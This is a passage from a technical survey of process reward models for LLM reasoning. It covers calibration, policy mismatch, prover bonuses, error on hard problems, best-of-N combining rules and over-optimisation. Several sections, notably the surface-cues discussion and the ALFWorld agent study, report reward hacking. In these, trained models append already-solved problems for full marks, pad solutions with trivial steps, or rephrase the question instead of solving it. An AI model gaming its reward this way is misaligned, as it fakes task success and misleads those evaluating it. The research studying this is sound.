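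BayesianPRM has 20 small output layers, or heads, on one shared network, each of which predicts the success probability. A further network learns from held-out rollout counts which heads to trust for a given prefix. The method then shifts weight towards the lower predictions. If head $m$ has weight $w_m$ and predicts $r_m$, its new weight is proportional to

$$w_m\,e^{-r_m/0.05}.$$

The size of the correction depends on how much the heads disagree. If two equally trusted heads predict 0.9 and 0.6, the adjustment lowers their average from 0.75 to 0.60. If they predict 0.72 and 0.70, it lowers the average only from 0.710 to 0.708. The calculation does not include the guided model, so if every head has learned that a strong labelling policy succeeds 90% of the time, the score stays at 0.9 even when a weak model is about to continue. The adjustment is a sensible precaution against learning error,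 but it addresses policy mismatch only where the heads happen to disagree.

The next table shows averages over four benchmarks with InternVL3-8B as the guided model. A single solution was right 51.8% of the time, and a majority vote among 16 solutions was right 54.3%. For the last two rows, Qiao and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the training data with rollouts from InternVL3-8B itself and used that fifth for calibration.

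| PRM | Rollouts from guided model | Brier score | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, soft labels | No | 0.209 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | No | 0.225 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | No | 0.173 | 56.5% |
| Quantile regression | Yes | 0.167 | 56.0% |
| BayesianPRM | Yes | 0.123 | 56.8% |

BetaPRM, which learns from success counts, was worse calibrated than the standard PRM but selected slightly more accurately. The same happened with Qwen3-VL-8B as the guided model, although the difference in accuracy was only 0.1 points. Both differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence that BetaPRM is the better selector. They better support the conclusion that a PRM can be better calibrated without selecting more accurately.

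The two BayesianPRM rows are the most informative about mismatch. Using rollouts from the guided model cut the Brier score by 29%, a larger reduction than the BayesianPRM design had achieved over the standard PRM, but best-of-16 improved by only about a quarter of a point. This fits the earlier observation that finished solutions have no policy mismatch left. Qiao and colleagues did not test beam search, where matched labels can help more.

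### Scoring progress under a different model

So far the mismatch has been an accident. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, introduce one on purpose. They keep an estimate of success under the guided policy, $q_\pi$, and add a bonus for how much the latest step changed the chance of success under another policy $\mu$, which they call the *prover*:

$$\text{score}=q_\pi^{\text{after}}+\alpha\big(q_\mu^{\text{after}}-q_\mu^{\text{before}}\big).$$

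The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

One argument for the bonus concerns steps that start from different prefixes. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and another, from a different prefix, raises it from 0.25 to 0.45. Ranking by $q$ keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. If, for illustration, the prover is the guided policy itself and $\alpha=1$, the scores become 0.50 and 0.65, and the search keeps the helpful step. This would be a mistake if the model then had to finish by plain sampling, because a 0.55 chance of success is still better than 0.45. The bonus can help only if the search continues and improving prefixes tend to keep improving, or if it helps the beam keep more varied approaches. Setlur and colleagues do find more variety, in that beam search with the bonus produced at least one correct solution more often than beam search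 on $q_\pi$ alone.

The second argument is for using a different model as the prover. If the guided model almost always fails, $q_\pi$ is near zero before and after every step, so no step seems to matter. A very strong prover has the same problem, because its success probability stays high whether the last step was useful or merely restated the question.

A convenient prover in between is the guided policy with $K$ attempts and a way to pick the best one. If it always picks a correct attempt when there is one, its success probability is $1-(1-q)^K$, where $q$ is the success probability of a single attempt. This table shows how much that probability differs between two steps.

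| $q$ of the two steps | Difference, $K=1$ | Difference, $K=4$ | Difference, $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Allowing four attempts nearly triples the contrast on a hard problem but removes most of it on an easier one. The expression equals the average hard label from $K$ rollouts, so a PRM trained on hard labels in effect scores prefixes for such a prover.

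A good prover must distinguish between steps and also prefer the right ones. *Rewarding Progress* proves a lower bound on how much the guided policy improves in one round of reinforcement learning. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's progress scores across the guided policy's steps, and shrinks when those scores conflict with the guided policy's own. The labelling policy in the two-route example would be a poor prover because it separates the routes by only 0.1 and prefers the wrong one. The theory doesn't require the prover to be strong, so a weaker model can also qualify.

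Setlur and colleagues tested this on MATH with Google's Gemma models at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A best-of-4 prover guided the 2-billion model better than a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover at every beam size. They then used the three models as provers for one another, with a beam size of 16. The 9-billion prover was best for the 2-billion model, and the 27-billion prover was best for the 9-billion model. For the 27-billion model, the weaker 9-billion prover worked better than the 27-billion one.

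With a best-of-4 prover, beam search was 8 to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model, but that comparison changes both the search method and the scorer. A fairer comparison, for the 9-billion model, is between beam search with the bonus and beam search on $q_\pi$ alone. The bonus made the search about eight times as compute-efficient. In both comparisons, the beam search with the bonus still used $q_\pi$ as part of the score and to choose the final answer. The prover's scores therefore supplemented a matched PRM, so the gains provide little evidence about using a mismatched PRM on its own.

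When the same scores were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, although both soon overtook it. Models rewarded with a strong prover's raw success probability learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

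## Errors on unfamiliar problems and solution styles

If a developer labels every training prefix with an unlimited number of rollouts from the same model that the PRM will guide, labelling bias and policy mismatch are zero, and all of $r-q$ is learning error. This error can still be large, because search keeps producing prefixes that are not in the training data. When the network can't predict whether such a prefix will succeed, its score tends towards the average label of similar-looking training prefixes. The score is too high if those prefixes came from easier problems.

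Few studies measure this error, $r-q$, directly. Qiao and colleagues' test on an unfamiliar geometry dataset comes closest. Most other tests check only whether a PRM can find wrong steps. They are still informative, because a PRM that can't follow the mathematics is unlikely to predict $q$ well.

### Many labels from few problems

A developer can produce a million labels from a few thousand problems, but labels for the same problem tend to resemble one another. If the labels of two solutions to one problem have correlation $\rho$, then for estimating an average, $s$ solutions are worth about

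$$\frac{s}{1+(s-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.3$, ten solutions are worth 2.7 and forty are worth 3.1. Sampling four times as many solutions per problem then adds 17% more information, while using four times as many problems adds 300%.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, separately varied the number of mathematics questions (up to 11,000) and the number of solutions per question (up to 40). For the same amount of data, reward models trained on more questions selected better solutions than those trained on more solutions per question. The gain grew nearly linearly with the number of questions.

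Extra data of the same kind can add very little. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* used a public set of 565,000 labelled solutions to problems with images. A PRM trained on a random quarter of the set came fairly close to one trained on all of it, and a PRM trained on a selected tenth matched the PRM trained on the full set. The tenth was selected to favour solutions that contain both good and bad steps and whose good steps had high rollout success rates. Fewer than 8% of the solutions in the full set contain both kinds of step.

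### How error detection falls with difficulty

ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, has four parts of increasing difficulty. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used it to test the Qwen team's filtered 7-billion-parameter PRM and a 26-billion-parameter judge that had no training on step labels. They built the judge by adding an output layer to Qwen3.8-27B. The layer assigns probabilities to a list of options and was trained on general decision making. As a control, they also took verdicts from Qwen3.8-27B's next-token probabilities, which is the usual method. They used 100 labelled solutions to set the calibration and cut-offs for all three.

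The table also includes two PRMs from *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and one that Gadetsky and colleagues trained on the PRM800K solutions without using their labels. All figures are F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 7B, PRM800K labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
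| Qwen 14B, no labels | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 81.1 | 77.3 | 65.9 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, next-token verdicts | 72.5 | 72.1 | 64.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, decision layer | 81.6 | 79.9 | 73.6 | 73.7 |

Every model does worse on olympiad problems than on school arithmetic. The drop is largest with Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, but bad labels can't be the whole cause, because the PRM trained without labels also loses 18 points. Both versions of the 27-billion-parameter model lose only 8 or 9 points. Their smaller drop is probably due to the larger and newer base model rather than the decision layer, since the ordinary version drops as little as the one with that layer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that step labels are useless.

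Olympiad problems also make the test harder in ways that have little to do with PRMs, since even experts agree less often about where a solution goes wrong. A higher F1 score also does not necessarily mean better selection. The original Math-Shepherd PRM has an F1 of 31.5 on ProcessBench and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has 73.5, but when Gadetsky and colleagues used each to choose among eight solutions, accuracy was 60.4% and 60.6%, respectively.

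Agnihotri and Kapoor checked their judge's verdicts against success rates. For each of 800 failed answers by Qwen3-1.7B to hard problems, they sampled four rollouts from just before the step the judge flagged and four from just after it. The success rate fell from 13.3% to 6.9% across the flagged step, but barely changed across a randomly chosen step (9.1% to 9.7%). A judge of step correctness can therefore find points where $q$ drops, even on problems the guided model usually fails.

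### Overconfidence on hard problems

The same judge can estimate the probability that a finished answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated it on 1,024 answers that other models gave to MATH problems, 36% of which were correct. Its estimates were slightly too low for Qwen3-1.7B's answers to a broad set of MATH problems. On the problems that Qwen3-1.7B mostly fails, its estimates averaged 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

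A change in the share of correct answers would produce some of this error by itself. If right answers look the same in both sets, and wrong ones do too, a probability $p$ that was calibrated at a success rate of $\pi$ should become $p'$ at a success rate of $\pi'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi=0.36$ and $\pi'=0.17$, an estimate of 0.50 should be 0.27. This correction can't improve the judge's ranking, which was also worse on the hard problems. A correct answer outscored an incorrect one with probability 0.89, compared with 0.956 on the broader set. Some of that difference is expected, because when a set mixes easy and hard problems, a judge can get many comparisons right by recognising which problem is easy.

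### Surface cues

A PRM can also reduce its training loss by using features that merely accompany good steps, such as length or a tidy format. Reinforcement learning exposes these shortcuts because it trains a model to produce whatever scores highly. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a 14-billion-parameter PRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without strict format rules, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM evaluated the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

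When the reward included the fraction of steps marked correct, the model split simple operations into many tiny steps. This is partly a fault in the reward formula, but the PRM also judged the resulting long solutions inaccurately and marked few of their steps as wrong.

Careful human labels don't stop a model from exploiting a PRM's errors. Gadetsky and colleagues trained one PRM on PRM800K with its labels and another on the same solutions without them. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, training collapsed within 50 iterations using the first PRM's scores but ran to the end using the second's. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited both PRMs. The cause of the difference is still unclear.

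PRMs may also use the final answer as a shortcut. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) compared the scores of two PRMs, one of them trained on PRM800K, with human ratings of the reasoning and with the correctness of the answer. It concludes that the scores depend mostly on whether the answer is correct. This is a learning error in a PRM trained to judge steps. The error may do little harm when choosing among finished solutions, but a partial solution has no final answer for the PRM to use.

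*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests which kinds of flaw PRMs miss. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular flaw, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a redundant step. The benchmark has 6,216 problems in nine categories, including one of alternative correct solutions. On its 100-point scale, humans scored 83.8, the 14 open PRMs averaged 57.7, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.5.

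The PRMs did worst on redundant steps, averaging 50.5. This hardly matters for search, because a redundant step usually doesn't change $q$. Their average of 54.4 on missing conditions is more worrying, because a solution that ignores a condition can read smoothly and still reach a wrong answer. However, these flaws were planted, and models may make different ones on their own.

### Long reasoning traces

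Current reasoning models write long solutions in which they try approaches, check results and sometimes change course. Most PRM training data is quite different. It contains few examples of a mistake followed by its correction, because labelling usually stops at the first error.

*First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer on five mathematics benchmarks. The later text mostly confirmed that answer and seldom corrected it, so $q$ often changes little after the first candidate answer, however much checking follows. This is consistent with the evidence that models repair mistakes, because they can also do so before they reach any answer. A PRM has to distinguish checks that confirm a right answer from similar-looking checks that confirm a wrong one, and short training solutions provide few examples to learn this from.

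The clearest failure so far is that of ReasonEval on the R1 models' long solutions. The Qwen PRM selected well from the same models' solutions, so not every PRM fails on long solutions.

Pandit and colleagues built a benchmark from solutions by 2025 frontier models and found that some verifiers scoring above 60% on ProcessBench scored below 20% on the new benchmark. Solution style may partly explain the gap, but the new benchmark also has harder, mostly open-ended problems and different labelling rules.

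Several 2026 studies did not test the hardest case for a PRM, which is predicting $q$ partway through a current reasoning model's trace. Gadetsky and colleagues tested selection on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models that write ordinary short solutions, and Agnihotri and Kapoor switched off Qwen3-1.7B's long reasoning mode. Kong and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but as judges of finished proofs.

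### Outside mathematics

In 2024, Hou and colleagues trained PRMs with step labels for mathematics only, and used whole-answer labels for code and general conversation. On MATH500, these PRMs were better than outcome reward models at choosing among 64 solutions. The 9-billion-parameter PRM also beat its outcome counterpart on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but lost on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 32-billion-parameter PRM did the reverse. This reversal looks more like noise than evidence that skill in mathematics carries over to other subjects.

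Developers have since built PRMs for particular fields, such as *FunPRM* for code. General judges have improved too, but unevenly. After calibration on MATH alone, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge had an expected calibration error of 0.07 to 0.09 on general knowledge, instruction following and GPQA. On code the error was 0.14, and only 74% of the programs it had originally scored above 0.9 were correct. The judge reads a program without running it, so it can easily miss a case where the program fails. Refitting the calibration on 100 labelled programs reduced the error to 0.09. These figures are for finished answers, which are easier to check than partial ones.

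*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) studied an agent playing ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Both the agent and the PRM were Llama models with 3 billion parameters. The PRM learned from success rates in the agent's own games, and reinforcement learning then trained the agent to choose actions the PRM scored highly. With a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while the PRM's scores kept rising.

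The labels were the agent's own success rates, so labelling bias contributed little to the error. Policy mismatch grew as training changed the agent, although a penalty kept the agent close to its starting point. The remaining error was learning error, which the agent came to exploit during training.

For a PRM trained on 70,000 rollouts, Choudhury reports only success rates, from a comparison of two loss functions that performed about equally well. Without the matching PRM scores, we can't tell whether the extra data stopped the exploitation. A related experiment suggests that better estimates help. In one run with 10,000 rollouts, success fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Adding a progress bonus, estimated from 70,000 rollouts of a reference policy, stabilized training and brought success to 82%.

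Choudhury also trained several PRMs on separate parts of the data to try to detect the problem, but this failed because all their scores kept rising. This result suggests caution about methods such as BayesianPRM, which lower a score only where predictions disagree. Retraining the PRM on new rollouts from the updated agent worked better, and success rose from 65% to 88% over three rounds.

### Do PRMs that write out their reasoning generalise better?

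An ordinary PRM judges each step in a single pass through the network. Generative PRMs write an analysis first, so they can redo a calculation. GenPRM also writes a short program to check the step, runs it and reads the result before giving a score. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 23,000 examples built only from MATH problems, so the olympiad parts of ProcessBench test whether it generalises to harder problems. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter version with a PRM trained on the same data to score steps directly.

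| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 63.9 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| Written reasoning | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Written reasoning, eight votes | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 |

Writing out the reasoning adds about 15 points at every difficulty level. From MATH to Omni-MATH, the direct PRM loses 9.9 points and GenPRM loses 10.5, so GenPRM checks unfamiliar problems better but is no less sensitive to difficulty. Averaging eight separate analyses helps more on hard problems, adding 7.0 points on Omni-MATH and 2.3 on GSM8K. Most of GenPRM's benefit comes from the written analysis, since a version trained without programs still averaged 78.8 with eight votes.

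Rahman and colleagues found no such benefit on ProcessBench, where their PRM scored 67.5 when it judged steps directly and 65.7 when it explained its judgements. They started from an ordinary instruction-following model, whereas Zhao and colleagues started from one already trained on long reasoning, which may account for the difference. But the version with explanations worked better as a reward for reinforcement learning. The model trained with it averaged 41.1% on three mathematics tests, compared with 34.0% for the model trained with the direct version.

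Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that generative PRMs need extra computation, which is a particular burden in search. A beam search that keeps four prefixes and samples four next steps of 80 tokens from each generates 1,280 tokens per round. If the PRM writes 300 tokens about each step, scoring takes another 4,800, or 38,400 with eight votes per step. The search could use the same computation to sample many more solutions, so a generative PRM has to outperform an ordinary PRM with a much larger sampling budget.

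Both generative PRMs are also meant to judge whether steps are correct. GenPRM's labels start from rollouts, and a step counts as good if the success rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it. But Zhao and colleagues then apply consensus filtering with a model judge, which removes about half the data, probably including most solutions with prefixes like B. A PRM that checks steps more carefully is more likely to detect the mistake in B and give B a low score, even though B is a good prefix to continue from.

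## Choosing among finished solutions

Best-of-N samples $N$ solutions independently, scores every step with a PRM, combines each solution's step scores into one number and returns the solution with the highest number, breaking ties at random. The PRM only has to separate right answers from wrong ones, because the policy has already finished its solutions.

### Six ways to combine step scores

The combining rule can decide which solution wins. Suppose a PRM gives these scores to three invented solutions:

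- X: 0.85, 0.85, 0.85
- Y: 0.95, 0.95, 0.40, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95
- Z: 0.98, 0.96, 0.90, 0.30

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.30 | X |
| Product | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.25 | X |
| Mean | 0.850 | 0.858 | 0.785 | Y |
| Sum | 2.55 | 5.15 | 3.14 | Y |
| Maximum | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 | Z |

If the scores are success probabilities, the last one is the natural choice for ranking finished solutions. It is based on the whole solution, so it supersedes the earlier scores, and the number of steps has no direct effect. The drawback is that the ranking depends on a single score, so the PRM works as an outcome reward model.

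The *product* suits a PRM trained on labels that stop at the first error. Such a PRM has seen only steps whose predecessors were all correct, so its score estimates the probability that a step is correct if the earlier ones are. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that the whole solution is free of mistakes:

$$P(\text{all } T \text{ steps correct})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(\text{step } t \text{ correct}\mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t-1 \text{ correct}).$$

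(This is approximate, because later steps can also reveal an earlier mistake, and the PRM has read only as far as step $t$.)

Multiplying the success probabilities after each step counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. If one solution has four steps and another has twelve, and the success probability is 0.8 after every step, both are equally likely to be right. But their products are 0.41 and 0.07. Those figures would be correct if 0.8 were the probability that each step is valid given that the earlier steps are valid, because each extra step would then add risk.

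The *minimum* treats a solution as only as good as its weakest step. If the scores are conditional probabilities, the minimum is an upper bound on their product, and it ignores how many other steps are doubtful. If the scores are success probabilities, it penalises Y for a low point from which Y later recovered. It also slightly disadvantages long solutions, because they have more steps that could score low by chance.

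Taking the *mean* of the step scores can let a long solution score well despite a fatal mistake. Nineteen scores of 0.95 and one of 0.05 average 0.905, which is higher than the average of twenty scores of 0.90. A model can also raise its mean by adding trivial steps, much as the model in *ScalePRM* did when its reward included the fraction of steps marked correct.

The *sum* favours longer solutions, so twelve steps scored 0.5 beat six scored 0.95. It makes sense when each score measures progress as a change in success probability, because those changes add up to the difference between the final and initial probabilities. The *maximum* is the weakest choice, because it ignores every mistake after the best step and gives longer solutions more chances of one high score.

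### Which errors change the choice

Overconfidence on hard problems does no harm in best-of-N if it raises every candidate's combined score equally. Whether it does depends partly on the rule for combining step scores. Adding a constant to every step score doesn't change the ranking under the last-step, minimum, mean and maximum rules, but it favours long solutions under the sum. Under the product, lowering every step score by 10% reduces a four-step solution's combined score by 34% and a twelve-step solution's by 72%.

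Errors that differ between candidates do not cancel. Choosing the highest of $N$ scores favours solutions whose scores are too high, and the largest overestimate tends to grow as $N$ increases. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the value.

A test that pools many problems can make a scorer look better at choosing among solutions to the same problem than it is. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined scores for AI-written fixes to software bugs. A correct fix outscored an incorrect one with probability 0.79 when the two could come from different tasks, but only 0.75 when they came from the same task. The difference comes from recognising easy tasks, which does not help in choosing between two fixes for the same bug.

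The combining rule can also reintroduce policy mismatch. The last score has no mismatch because the solution is finished, but every rule except the last-step rule uses earlier scores, which depend on which model would have continued from those steps.

### What happens as N grows

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the accuracy of best-of-N on a single problem, with the possible scores sorted into levels from lowest to highest. Let $r_b$ be the probability that a sampled solution gets level $b$, $c_b$ the probability that it gets level $b$ and is correct, and $R_b$ the probability that it gets level $b$ or lower.

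The best of $N$ scores is at level $b$ if all $N$ are at that level or lower, but not all are lower. This has probability $R_b^N-R_{b-1}^N$. Best-of-N then returns a random solution from that level, which is correct with probability $c_b/r_b$. Adding up the levels gives

$$A_N=\sum_b\big(R_b^N-R_{b-1}^N\big)\frac{c_b}{r_b}.$$

The top level has $R_b=1$, so its weight is $1-(1-r_{\text{top}})^N$. As $N$ grows, this weight tends to 1, so accuracy tends to $c_{\text{top}}/r_{\text{top}}$, the share of correct solutions among those with the highest score.

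Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, and the PRM gives its top score to 40% of the correct solutions and 3% of the wrong ones. Correct solutions with the top score then make up 2% of all samples, and wrong ones 2.85%. As the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of picking a top-scoring solution tends to $2/4.85$, or about 41%, even though the candidates almost certainly include a correct solution.

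The table shows how accuracy approaches that limit if this PRM gives all other solutions the same lower score. The last column is for a second PRM that differs only in giving an even higher score to one kind of wrong solution, which makes up 0.2% of samples.

| $N$ | Correct solution present | Accuracy, first PRM | Accuracy, second PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 10% | 10% |
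| 16 | 56% | 24% | 24% |
| 64 | 96% | 40% | 36% |
| 256 | 100% | 41% | 26% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 41% | 6% |

The second PRM's accuracy peaks near $N=66$ and then falls towards zero. This is over-optimisation, in which selecting too strongly on an imperfect score lowers true quality. A test with 16 samples would not have revealed the difference between the two PRMs.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that accuracy at small $N$ generally can't predict accuracy at large $N$. Their analysis uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct solutions a scorer accepts against the share of wrong ones as its threshold changes. If the curve has slope $s$ at the origin, where the threshold is strictest, and the policy is right with probability $p$, accuracy tends to

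$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-p)}.$$

For the first PRM, $s=0.40/0.03=13.3$, which again gives 41%. Small-$N$ accuracy depends mainly on the other end of the curve. On one school arithmetic question, Dorner and colleagues found that different scorers performed similarly with few samples but diverged as the number of samples grew. Iyengar's results also suggest this. When Iyengar fitted the formula to a small labelled sample, its forecasts of the accuracy of highest-score selection were no better than those from an ordinary power-law curve.

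The limit also depends on how often the policy solves the problem. If the PRM again gives its top score to 40% of the correct solutions and 3% of the wrong ones, the limit is 93% for a problem the policy solves half the time and 12% for one it solves 1% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses a similar model, with easy and hard tasks and a checker that accepts some wrong solutions and rejects some right ones.

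Average accuracy can also make extra samples look more useful than they are. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include a correct one 96% of the time. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

### Hard, soft and outcome labels compared

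*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* compares PRMs trained on hard and soft labels with an outcome reward model and with a PRM trained on a compromise label. If a fraction $\hat q$ of the rollouts succeeds, the compromise label is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\big(1-\hat q+\hat q\,e^{\eta}\big).$$

The formula comes from a reinforcement learning objective that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. It gives the soft label when $\eta$ is near zero and the hard label when $\eta$ is very large. One success in 16 rollouts becomes 0.06 as a soft label, 0.17 with $\eta=2$, 0.72 with $\eta=10$ and 1 as a hard label. The formula therefore still overestimates $q$, but by less than a hard label does.

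Mistral-MetaMath-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct supplied the labels. Each wrote 15 solutions per problem from GSM8K and MATH and 16 rollouts per step, which gave about 1.5 million labelled steps per model. The experimenters trained all the reward models from Llama-3.1-8B and scored each solution by its lowest step score. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with 4 and 64 candidates.

| Model writing the solutions | Model supplying the labels | One sample | Soft | Hard | Outcome | Compromise |
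|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | Same | 29.4% | 33.9 → 39.7% | 34.4 → 40.1% | 34.3 → 39.3% | 34.8 → 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Same | 42.8% | 50.2 → 50.9% | 50.5 → 53.1% | 49.2 → 51.5% | 50.8 → 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 51.0% | 51.4 → 55.4% | 51.8 → 55.6% | 52.6 → 53.4% | 52.6 → 57.0% |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.2% | 67.5 → 68.3% | 69.2 → 68.8% | not tested | 69.1 → 70.4% |

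When the same model generated both the solutions and the labels, step labels had no consistent advantage over outcome labels. With 64 DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct solutions, the outcome model beat the soft-label PRM on MATH500 and matched it on GSM8K. The outcome model did worse on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. With those solutions, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 89.1% with eight candidates to 88.1% with 64, which was no better than using a single sample.

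Hard labels beat soft ones in every row of the table at $N=64$, but only the 2.2-point gap for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct is large compared with the variation between repeated runs. The paper suggests that hard labels reduce noise in the estimates. The minimum rule may also contribute to their advantage. Suppose two solutions begin with the same step, after which the labelling model succeeds 20% of the time. A perfect soft-label PRM scores that step 0.2 in both. If it then scores the last step of the correct solution 1.0 and that of the wrong one 0.3, both solutions still have a minimum of 0.2, so the rule can't distinguish them. With 16 rollouts, the average hard label for the first step is 0.97, so the last step determines which solution ranks higher. Soft labels might therefore do better with the last-step rule, and this study can't show that they are worse for best-of-N in general.

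Best-of-64 helped less when another model had supplied the labels. According to the paper, a weaker labelling model fails after some steps that a stronger model can handle, so the PRM scores those steps too low. The minimum rule would pass that error on to the finished solution's score. But the stronger models also had fewer easy problems left to gain from. The experimenters tested each of them with labels from only one source, so the results don't separate these two causes.

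The compromise label scored highest in every row at $N=64$, usually by one or two points. The best value of $\eta$ is less certain. In a separate test on MATH, accuracy at $N=64$ varied irregularly between 37.4% and 41.0% as $\eta$ increased from 0.1 to 20. If that test used 500 problems, the standard error of each figure is about two points. The pattern was clearer on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 86.1% at $\eta=0.1$ to 88.8% at $\eta=15$ and then fell.

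The experimenters also trained smaller PRMs on the Mistral labels. Accuracy on MATH500 kept rising up to $N=64$ with a 3-billion-parameter PRM and levelled off after $N=16$ with a 1-billion-parameter one. The paper calls the 1-billion-parameter result severe reward hacking, another name for over-optimisation, but its table shows accuracy falling by at most 0.7 points, which is within the variation between runs.

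Selection can also improve the policy itself. The experimenters had each labelling model write 16 solutions per training question, then fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring ones. With one attempt per problem, the Mistral model's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 30.4% with soft-label selection, 31.5% with hard-label selection and 32.5% with the compromise.

### How much over-optimisation can cost

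In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound the damage for any scorer with a given mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$, measured on solutions sampled from the policy. A second quantity, $C$, measures how rarely the policy produces good solutions. If solutions are simply right or wrong and the policy is right with probability $p$, then $C=1/p$. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of perfect selection by at most

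$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good solution. The second grows because best-of-N can select a given solution up to $N$ times as often as the policy generates it, so the mean squared error on the chosen solution can be as high as $N\varepsilon^2$.

The bound on the shortfall is lowest, at about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, when $N$ is about $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is smaller than the best-of-N bound, and that in some cases best-of-N can't reach this limit for any $N$. Those cases need more than two grades of quality. With right-or-wrong answers, the first term of the bound falls exponentially, roughly as $e^{-N/C}$, and best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is already close to optimal. For mathematics graded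 on the final answer, the difficulty is therefore choosing $N$.

These are worst-case results. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the second term reaches 1 at $N=100$, and beyond that the bound guarantees nothing. Squared error also includes constant offsets, which don't affect best-of-N. A PRM that scored every solution exactly 0.3 too high would have $\varepsilon=0.3$ and still choose perfectly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that another measure of error might give tighter bounds.

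Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly a high score can favour a solution. It samples a solution $y$ with a probability equal to its probability under the policy multiplied by

$$w(y)=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r(y)$ is the solution's score, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and the method chooses $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. Extra samples make the procedure more exact but do not make the selection more extreme.

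Suppose the second PRM from the earlier example has three score levels: 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. With $\beta=0.02$, $\lambda$ is 0.49. The deceptive solutions, scored 1.0, get a weight of 25 and those scored 0.9 get a weight of 20, but the deceptive ones are so rare that the method returns one only 5% of the time. Accuracy is 41% however large the sampling budget, compared with a peak of 36% for best-of-N. But if $\beta$ is 0.0002 or below, only the deceptive solutions have positive weight, and accuracy is zero.

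Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with the cautious method using general-purpose reward models that score whole answers. With the smallest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 solutions from Phi-3-Mini lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. They tuned $\beta$ for the cautious method but fixed $N$ at a very high value, so the comparison doesn't show that the cautious method beats best-of-N with a sensible $N$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies a different form of pessimism, also reports that best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as $N$ grows, while its own method keeps improving.

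### Does accuracy have a single peak?

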